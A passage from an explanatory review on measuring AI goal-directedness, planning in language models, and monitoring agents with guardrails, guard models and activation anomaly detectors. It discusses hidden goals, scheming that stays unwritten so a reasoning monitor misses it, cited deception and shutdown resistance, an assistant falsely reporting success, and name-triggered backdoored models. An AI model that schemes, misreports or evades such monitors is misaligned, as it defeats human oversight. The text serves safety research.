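where *s* is what the system observes, *d* is its output and *U* is the utility function. With β at zero, the policy is random. As β grows, the policy takes the best action more and more reliably. The goal-directedness of the system's actual policy π is then

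MEG(π) = max over β of E[ln π′(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of possible outputs and the average E is over what the system actually does. For a series of choices, the measure adds up these terms.

In the simplest example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, because e^β/(e^β + e^−β) = 2/2.5 = 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

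A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success, although they mention that one could give such scores a minus sign.

### Directed at what?

The same calculation applies to a detector. Suppose a server is under attack half the time, and a detector that reports "attack" or "clear" is right 80% of the time. If the goal is a correct report, the detector also scores 0.19, because the two reports correspond to the mouse's left and right, and the state of the server corresponds to the position of the cheese.

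Now suppose the goal is to keep the server free of attacks. If the reports go into a log that nobody reads, they can't affect the server, so every policy does equally well. Assuming that the system has this goal then predicts its behaviour no better than random guessing, so the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot influence.

The scores change if somebody acts on the reports. Suppose an analyst isolates the server if and only if the detector reports an attack, and intruders steal data only from servers under attack that she hasn't isolated.

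| Possible goal | Nobody reads the reports | The analyst acts on them |
|---|---|---|
| The report is correct | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| The server is isolated | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody steals data | 0 | 0.10 |
| The server is isolated exactly when under attack | 0 | 0.19 |

The detector scores 0 in both columns for isolating the server because it reports "attack" exactly half the time, as a random policy would. It scores 0.10 for preventing theft because its report affects that goal only when there is an attack, which is half the time.

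Calling the detector goal-directed, or not, makes little sense without naming the goal. It is directed at correct reports to some degree, just as the mouse is directed at cheese, but that gives no reason to expect it to tamper with the server to make its reports come true. For AI safety, the important scores are those that measure how directed the system is at states of the world outside the report.

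The last row of the table shows that MEG can't always distinguish a detector that aims only at accuracy from a system that aims to get servers isolated at the right times. If the analyst follows every report, correct reports and correctly isolated servers always occur together, so both systems get the same score. Telling them apart requires breaking that link, for example by having the analyst do the opposite of what each report suggests. The detector's scores would stay the same if it kept reporting as before, because MEG treats avoiding a goal like pursuing it. A system that aimed to get the right servers isolated would start to misreport.

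If a faulty detector always reports "attack", the analyst isolates the server permanently, and the detector gets the maximum score of 0.69 for keeping it isolated, just as in the example of the rock in the pipe. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures behaviour only under current conditions, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from coincidental ones.

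### Searching for an unknown goal

Auditors looking for a hidden goal won't know which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues therefore extend MEG to a class of utility functions and report the highest score. They can represent the class with a neural network and adjust its weights to find the utility function that best predicts the behaviour.

The auditors still have to decide what the utility functions may depend on. If the functions can depend on the system's own outputs, any system that always responds the same way gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards that behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal very little.

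One test of the search used a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without the wind blowing it off a cliff. Enlarging the goal from one square to two, three or four lowered the optimal policy's score for the true reward from 37.8 to between 16 and 22, because more policies reach an easy goal by chance, so reaching it provides less evidence. The score for the best utility function that the search could find stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy still headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

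The search can miss the best explanation, so its result is only a lower bound. With a one-square goal, it found a score of 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the true reward. In larger environments, calculating MEG may take too much computation to be feasible. The calculation also requires being able to run other policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough.

One theorem shows that if a system can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, it scores at least as high for pursuing goals about tomorrow's state as for pursuing goals about next week's. An auditor who suspects that an agent has a long-term goal, such as slowly gathering resources, can therefore look for evidence in what it does to its surroundings today. This works only if she measures everything through which the agent could affect the future. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that she missed something.

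### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

Some of their cases concern goals that behaviour can't affect. In a maze without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random do equally well. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, its choice of direction is also uninformative. MEG is 0 in the maze without cheese, and also near the black hole if every outcome there has the same utility. That seems right for a measure of evidence, because these environments provide none. A score of 0 would be a serious problem only if someone read it as proof that the mouse doesn't want cheese.

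Their argument about the granularity of goals is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any protein or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or save the cheese for later. Experimenters can separate some of these goals by swapping in another kind of cheese or delaying the meal. But it is always possible to add another condition to the description of a goal, so no finite set of experiments will rule out every refinement. The detector has the same problem, since the goals "correct reports" and "correct isolation" lead to different behavior only when somebody breaks the link between them.

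Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the usual diagrams describe a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically. They imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one sees the other walk away from the smell, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, and the computation needed to work this out grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A monitor and an intruder are in a similar position, so this objection applies directly to security. But it shows only that measurement may be impractical, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that a failure to measure something isn't evidence of its absence.

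Looking inside a system may not show whether it pursues a goal either. A mouse could find cheese by searching for anything yellow, and then its brain would contain no representation of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals leave recognisable traces by training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance when there were enough networks for a reliable result.

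This failure is only weak evidence that goals leave no internal trace. The small networks were classifiers that differed only in their training data, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may partly reflect the choice of probe. Earlier work by Xu and Rivera looked for goal-directedness in networks' activations, which change with the input, rather than in their raw weights.

The researchers who proposed these measures already concede much of the objection. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative, Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the chosen variables, and MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides. But two auditors who agree on the variables, the possible goals and the environment will calculate the same score. Safety questions often narrow these choices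 a lot. For example, auditors can test whether a monitor favours outcomes in which nobody switches it off, even if the question of whether it has goals is too vague to test.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings. They would prefer to place agents in realistic simulations and study how persistent or sensitive to norms their behaviour becomes. An observer would still have to decide what an agent was persisting in, which brings back some of the same choices. Rajcic and Søgaard also note that simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI agents.

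### What past behaviour leaves open

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this under assumptions that favour the observer. The paper assumes that the system takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in its training environment. It also assumes that the observer knows how often each action led to each outcome there.

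In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. During training, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. A helps all of these patients and B helps half. Among the other 60%, each treatment helps a third.

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes everybody's blood pressure at that level. Treatment A may not be the best choice for them, because patients whose blood pressure is set by a drug may respond differently from patients who had that level without it. The training data contain nobody who took the second drug. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the world that match the training data exactly but make different predictions about the new patients.

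| | Treatment A helps | Treatment B helps |
|---|---|---|
| All patients in training | 60% | 40% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 80% | 20% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 40% | 80% |

An AI with the first model will choose A and one with the second will choose B. An AI's past behaviour does not show which model it has learned.

The data limit how effective each treatment can be. Treatment A must help at least the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already at that level, and it could help everyone. Treatment B must help between 20% and 80% of patients. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would not overlap and the AI would certainly choose A. In general, behaviour is easier to predict when the new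 conditions were common in training.

If the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change but not what, the observer cannot rule out any action, whatever the past data look like. An observer also cannot establish some of an AI's beliefs from its behaviour alone. One example is the belief that its decisions would have worked out differently for the same patients if they had belonged to another group.

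The most important case for hidden goals is when the observer doesn't know the utility function. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement shows a healthy patient. With the known goal, treatment A's expected utility could be at most 0.4 below B's. With the approximate goal, Bellot and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.64, which is weaker but still informative. If the observer can assume nothing about how the two goals are related, the limit is 1, which any two treatments would satisfy. An auditor searching for a hidden goal is close to this last position, because she is still trying to find out how the hidden goal relates to the intended one.

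These theorems concern what an observer can prove. The intentional stance requires only useful predictions, so an auditor might reasonably bet that the AI will choose A, because that prediction requires the fewest surprises. Bellot and colleagues show that she can also narrow the possibilities by observing the system in several environments or by learning which variables have hidden common causes. The benefit of several environments supports using interventions in the adaptation test, since each intervention is in effect another environment.

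Another way to predict a system's choices is to know its model of the world. Bellot and colleagues see their results as a reason to design AI systems with known world models, or to find methods for inferring the models that existing systems have learned. If the medical AI were a scaffold that chose treatments using a separate predictor, the hospital could use the predictor to estimate how well each treatment would work with the second drug, and so learn the AI's choice in advance. With an ordinary neural network, auditors mostly have to vary the situation and observe what the system does. This is easy with language models because researchers can describe a new situation in a prompt, but a model may behave differently when given a real chance to escape oversight than when given a description of one.

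## What experiments on language models show

To predict human text well, a language model has to model how people choose what to do next. Whether training also turns the model into an agent is a separate question, and researchers have begun to test parts of it by looking inside models and giving them small tasks with known best solutions.

### Predicting an agent and being one

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) discusses the difference between predicting an agent and being one. If a model only predicts, its apparent goal changes with the writer it imitates, for example between an analyst's log and an intruder's notes. A model that favoured keeping server 12 online would underestimate both the chance that the analyst disconnects the server and the chance that the intruder crashes it, even though the two writers want opposite things.

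An inner optimiser could produce such a bias. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how training could produce a network that itself runs a search, comparing possible outputs by a standard that may not match the loss. If every maze in training had a key beside the exit, a network that searches for exits and one that searches for keys would perform equally well in training, and would behave differently only in a maze with the key somewhere else. LawZero argues that its training method makes harmful goals of this kind very unlikely, but ordinary language models aren't trained that way.

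Neural networks can learn to look ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier findings. The chess program Leela Chess Zero represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting each player's move as one turn. A program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, represents the sequence of pushes that solves the puzzle. Both programs learned games with a clear aim, so they don't show whether a network trained to predict text also learns to look ahead.

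### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from an experiment with a single couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written one word after another and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen "rabbit" first and written a line to fit.

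The researchers broke the model's internal activations down into features, patterns that each respond to roughly one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", to fit the new ending. When they injected a feature for "green", the model produced that word even though it doesn't rhyme.

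*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts an internal representation as planning only if it has two effects. It must cause the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the activations isn't enough. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable output but plans nothing. Similarly, a model that has just read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it could write "is" next without that representation.

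### How common is planning?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku consists of a few persuasive examples in a model outsiders can't inspect. They devised a simpler test and ran it on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

To push a model from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", for example, the researchers collected 85 lines with each ending. They averaged the model's activations at the end of the lines in each group and took the difference. Then they added 1.5 times that difference to the activations at a single position and let the model write the next line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced an ordinary rhyme without the intervention. One model had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the difference added, it wrote "Soaring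 above bathed in a golden light".

The researchers then tested for backward planning, which means choosing earlier words to suit a later one. They removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the remaining words, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". Even with nothing to rhyme with, all 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had already made it more likely. In a similar test with questions, pushing a model towards a noun that begins with a consonant made it write "a" instead of "an" before it reached the noun.

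Other researchers found less planning in couplets. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that met their criteria for planning, and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Hanna and Ameisen report that even the larger Qwen3 models seldom plan far ahead in couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) measured how well classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from activations at different positions. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model tested had clearly more information about the rhyme at the line break than later in the line.

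These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies apply different standards. Nainani and colleagues look for a feature that represents a specific future word. Maar and colleagues mostly intervene at the last word of the first line, which a model has to use anyway to find a rhyme. Their intervention could therefore change which sound the model matches without altering any word it has already selected. The averages may also carry meaning. Many words ending in "-ight" relate to light and darkness, and that alone could make "golden" more likely.

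The evidence is stronger for planning one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model plans to write "accountant". The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in over 80% of the cases where it was correct, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made it much more likely to choose correctly, whereas multiplying random features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", probably because a model can usually get "a" right without planning.

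### A planned word is still a prediction

None of these results requires the model to have a preference about the world. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so an accurate predictor of poetry should consider likely rhymes from the start of the line.

Suppose poets who have written the carrot line end the next one with "rabbit" 70% of the time and "habit" 30% of the time. After "His hunger was", they write "like" in 40% of the lines that end in "rabbit" and 5% of those that end in "habit". The probability that the next word is "like" is then

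0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.295.

If someone changes the calculation so that only "habit" remains, the probability of "like" falls to 0.05, and the line will probably end in "habit". The representation of "rabbit" therefore affects both the last word and the words before it, as Hanna and Ameisen require, although every step in the calculation is still a prediction of what a poet would write.

If a model had a preference about the world, its choice of words would depend on their effects on readers. It might write "rabbit" because readers would then buy a rabbit. To detect this, researchers would have to change the effects while keeping the preceding text the same. The rhyming experiments changed the model's activations instead. They show that the model uses a representation of a later word, but not that it favours any outcome outside the poem.

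Planning still matters for safety because an agent with a hidden goal would need it. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model could use unwritten plans to scheme without alerting a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Choosing a rhyme half a dozen words ahead is very far from scheming, but it shows that a model can plan without writing the plan down.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku can't show whether planning comes from predicting text, because Anthropic had also trained the model to be a useful assistant. A better test compares a base model, which is trained only to predict text, with the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

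Maar and colleagues tested the base and tuned versions of every model except one, which had no open base version. The base models already showed planning by their measures. The tuned versions rhymed better and generally scored higher on planning. When a question had two reasonable answers, pushing a model towards one of them had a stronger effect on the tuned version than on the base version.

Nainani and colleagues compared the two versions of the small Gemma 2 model on short programming exercises. They began with 60 exercises that the tuned version had solved, so its perfect score on them is uninformative. Their method could classify the tuned version's solutions to 24 exercises, 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The base version solved all 11 exercises in the improvised group but only 7 of the 13 in the planned group. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 exercises, all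 six would have been in the planned group about 1.3% of the time. The difference is probably not due to chance, but exercises that call for planning may simply be harder.

In one exercise, the task was to write a program that calculates the *n*-th tetrahedral number, *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. When the tuned model was about to write the first bracket of the formula, a feature for the 2 in *n* + 2 was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model write a different program, which failed. The base model also planned towards the 2, but it planned towards a minus sign from a wrong formula too, and it followed the wrong plan. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. In another exercise, the task was to find the largest number that a list of digits can form. The tuned model planned to sort the digits, while the base model planned to use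 a "max" function and failed.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model can already do. They tested one small model on only a few exercises and applied a tool trained on the base version to both versions. Still, their conclusion agrees with the broader comparison by Maar and colleagues. Text prediction alone probably teaches a model some planning, and tuning probably makes it choose better plans.

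These comparisons don't address whether tuning changes which outcomes a model favours. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may make a model more sycophantic, but people in the training text also tend to agree with each other, and a base model may imitate them. A fair test would give the base and tuned models the same factual questions, with and without a user's mistaken opinion, and measure how much the opinion shifts each model's answers. A shift in the base model's answers would suggest imitation, and only the additional shift in the tuned model's answers could come from tuning.

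Bengio and colleagues suspect that both stages of training contribute to unwanted goals, and they cite growing evidence of deception and resistance to shutdown in existing models. That evidence shows that the behaviour occurs but not, on its own, how much each stage contributes to it.

### Effort relative to ability

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities for a given goal. Their measure is

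GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of random choices, and *R*\* is the best result that somebody with the model's abilities could achieve. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it actually builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

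The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four tasks in a simulated world with three to five blocks.

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block has a random error of about 10%, but the model can measure as often as it likes.
- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known heights into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
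- **Plan and execute:** find such a division and build it, although one action in five is replaced by a random one and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- **Combined:** measure the blocks, find a division and build it.

To estimate *R*\*, the researchers tested each skill on its own. For example, they recorded the error in a model's estimate when its only task was to find the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task with errors of that size.

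If two blocks are 9 and 8.5 cm tall, measuring each once puts them in the wrong order about 34% of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to about 11%. Yet every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any.

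Most models scored below 1 on at least some of the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and both scored very high on the plan-and-execute task, though neither did it perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified tower almost flawlessly but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, apart from the Gemini models, in a test of persistence that measured whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower.

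Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information-gathering task when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its ability.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that allowing for ability could in theory address some of their objections to behavioural tests, such as the case of a stone that can't move towards cheese. However, the best the stone can do is no better than chance, so the formula gives 0/0 and the measure is undefined, which seems right.

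A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has weak goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measurement. The test also assumes that a model understands how the skills fit together, though the models nearly always appeared to when the researchers inspected the logs. The scores are a poor guide to current systems because the researchers tested the models in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the simulated world's replies.

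Every goal in these tests came from the prompt, which is their main limitation as evidence of whether a model has become an agent. A high score shows that a model applies its abilities to an assigned goal, but a model that accurately imitated a conscientious worker would also score highly. The score doesn't show what the model would favour if nobody gave it a goal.

### A language model in a maze

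In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B and examined its internal activations. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. It received a complete map of a square grid as text and had to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. The grids had 7 to 15 cells on each side and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

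The share of optimal steps fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. It was 100% on open grids and 67% on the most maze-like ones. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against a simple habit such as usually going right, which would help on some versions of a grid and hurt on others.

A wrong step might mean that the model wasn't pursuing the goal, or that it had the wrong picture of the grid. To distinguish these, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict what was in each cell from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The network was right for about 70 to 75% of cells. The resulting map was imprecise, but the most likely positions it gave for the model and the goal were less than two steps off on average. Such a map doesn't by itself make a system an agent.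 Arghal and colleagues mention an earlier network that had learned only to predict moves in the board game Othello and also represented the state of the board.

On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence for this is modest, because two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal in an open space, so a wrong step would often look right on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's steps also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), which suggests the decoded map misses some of the model's information about the grid.

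The researchers also tried to read the model's next ten steps from its activations. They predicted the first step correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterward. Before reasoning, they predicted the first five steps correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a path through a grid often continues in the same direction. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterward. Reasoning seems to make the next step easier to read from the activations but the map harder to read.

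Decoding information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the starting position was different. Replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the model's next step in 456 attempts, whereas replacing them in all the layers together always did. The information that guides the model is apparently spread over many layers. The researchers haven't yet shown that the decoded maps and plans affect its choices.

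### The useless key

Three more grids contained a key. In the first, the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal. The second had no door. The third had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them.

| Grid | Runs in which the model took the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 17% | 98.9% |
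| Two routes, key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% (75.5% without a key in the grid) |

In the grid without a door, about 97% of all steps were optimal, and 75% of the rest went towards the key. Detours towards the key therefore made up only around two steps in a hundred. Some of those might have happened by chance, since there are few possible wrong steps in a narrow maze.

Fornasiere and colleagues consider a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome when all else is equal. The grid with two routes comes close to testing this, and the model chose the route with the key about two-thirds of the time. Unless it had some other reason to choose that route, it slightly preferred the key. But the preference was usually too weak to make the model take a detour, and it ignored the key in 83% of the runs that required one. An inner optimiser that searched for keys instead of exits would have collected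 the key nearly every time.

The detours could also be a habit. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour by whether the behaviour changes when the value of the outcome changes. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing out of habit even when it no longer wants the food. An equivalent test here would tell the model that the key is worthless, or that taking it ends the run. If the model still walked towards the key, that would suggest a habit.

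Arghal and colleagues used the same prompt for all three grids. It explained that keys open doors and that the model must collect the key before it can open one. It also stated each time whether the model was carrying a key. Given these instructions, a model might reasonably infer that a key on the map mattered, even without a door. The researchers had also set the model's reasoning effort to "low" because it often failed to finish reasoning about the harder grids. More reasoning might have corrected the mistake.

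Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. That would be a form of imitation, since people who play games usually pick up the keys they find. One test would be to keep the grid the same but call the object a pebble and leave out the explanation of keys and doors. If the model were no longer drawn to the object, the attraction would depend on the prompt's wording about keys. If it still went out of its way for the pebble, a habit of approaching marked cells would be a more likely explanation.

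Imitation, helped by a misleading prompt, is currently the best explanation of the results. It explains both the weak attraction and why the model ignored the key when it was in the way. Imitation could still do harm. If the investigating monitor collects an administrator's password that it doesn't need, because people in its training text usually take one when they can, the password is equally exposed whether the monitor had a goal, a habit or a tendency to imitate. The cause does affect how engineers can stop the behaviour. Rewording the assignment may be enough to prevent imitation, but a monitor that really favoured having passwords would look for another opportunity under the new wording.

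## Using predictors and anomaly detectors to monitor agents

If the investigating monitor tries to get an administrator's password, the company can stop it without first working out whether the cause was a goal, a habit or imitation. The scaffold runs every command, so engineers can make it check each one beforehand. One such check, called a guardrail, estimates the harm a proposed action would do and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The estimate can come from a system that only predicts, as Bengio told Wiblin.

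### A guardrail step by step

Suppose server 12 is again sending data to an outside address, and the agent proposes to disconnect it.

1. The agent writes the command. The scaffold holds it back and sends it to a predictor, together with the record of the investigation so far.
2. The predictor estimates the probability that running the command will cause a specified harm, such as the loss of customer data. The question can be in plain language. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of whether executing a piece of source code will pose a security risk.
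3. The scaffold compares the estimate with two thresholds. It runs the command if the estimate is below the lower one, refuses if it is above the upper one, and otherwise sends the command to an analyst.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the agent's record, and the agent continues or proposes something else.

Both thresholds follow from costs. Suppose the harm costs 1,000, refusing a harmless command costs 50, an analyst's check costs 5, and the analyst always decides correctly. If the probability of harm is *p*, running the command costs 1,000*p* on average and refusing it costs 50(1 − *p*). A check costs less than running the command when *p* is above 0.5%, and less than refusing it when *p* is below 90%. Because a check costs much less than either mistake, the analyst sees nearly every doubtful case.

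Delay can raise the effective cost of a check, because a thief may finish copying the data while the analyst reads. If a check effectively costs 40, she should see only commands with a 4% to 20% probability of theft. Once a check costs more than about 48, asking her is never worthwhile, and the system should run commands below a single threshold of 4.8% and refuse those above it.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

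A fixed risk threshold can block an action that reduces risk. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of losing customer data if server 12 stays connected and a 2% chance if the agent disconnects it. A guardrail that blocks every command with a risk above 1% would block the disconnection and leave the company with the 20% risk.

The Scientist AI's guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues designed for releasing a predictor's answers, avoids this by comparing the log-odds of harm with those under abstention. For an action *a*, a default action *a*₀ and a harm *H*, the rule becomes

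Δ = max(0, logit *P*(*H* | *a*) − logit *P*(*H* | *a*₀)),

where logit *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and each probability is for the case where the scaffold carries out that action. The scaffold withholds *a* if Δ is at least α. Disconnecting server 12 lowers the log-odds from −1.39 to −3.89, so Δ is zero and the command passes.

Using log-odds makes the rule strict about rare harms. If deleting a log file raises the chance of data loss from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, Δ is 4.6. If another command raises it from 50% to 70%, Δ is 0.85. With α at 1, the scaffold blocks the deletion and allows the other command, even though the other command adds about 200 times as much to the probability of data loss. This strictness suits harms that should almost never happen, such as a system escaping human oversight. For everyday losses, a threshold based on costs makes more sense.

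The rule also needs a safe default. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, and they say cases where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis. Server 12 is such a case. A proposal to watch it for another hour would have a Δ of zero, because watching is no worse than doing nothing, but the thief might finish in that hour. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for agents to have a conservative default action that replaces a proposal that looks too risky.

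People also have to choose *H*. If *H* includes only outages, the guardrail will block the disconnection, because it is certain to cause an outage, and the theft will continue. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition of harm that holds up under optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

The rule either releases an action or withholds it, with no human check. An engineer could add one by treating a withheld action as a request for review, though waiting for the review would cause a delay.

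### Failures that nobody listed

Many guardrails use a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Guard models are weak at detecting failures unlike any in their training data. This weakness is hard to test in commercial guard models because they were trained on so many kinds of failure. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of it, including extreme sycophancy, scheming and insecure code.

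In one example, every function call in the training data succeeds and has the label "safe". In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model labels the conversation safe, apparently because it learned that function calls are safe. An anomaly detector flags the conversation because the error message is unlike anything in the training data.

Feng and colleagues propose flagging a conversation if either the guard model's or the anomaly detector's score exceeds its threshold. This raised the average share of failures caught from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. More than half of the failures still went undetected. Combining the two monitors can also increase false alarms. If each flags a different 1% of safe conversations, the pair flags 2%, so engineers have to raise both thresholds to return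 to 1%.

### Unusual activity inside a model

A detector that reads only text cannot show whether a model reached an ordinary-looking answer in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, looks for such cases in the model's internal activations. It requires knowing what the model's activity normally looks like, but not understanding the model's reasoning. Learning what is normal takes four steps.

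1. Run the model on trusted inputs and record its activations at one layer.
2. Calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary together.
3. For a new input with activations *h*, calculate the Mahalanobis distance, *D* = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)).
4. Flag the input if *D* is above a threshold, for example one that only 5% of trusted inputs exceed.

For activations that follow a bell curve, *D*²/2 extends the backup server's anomaly score to many measurements. The covariance matrix makes *D* sensitive to unusual combinations of activations. For example, suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both equal 2, *D* is about 2.1. If one equals 2 and the other −2, *D* is about 8.9, although −2 is as common as 2 for each activation on its own.

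In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on models with a known hidden behavior. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule if the name came from another group, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then used them to score difficult questions with names from both groups.

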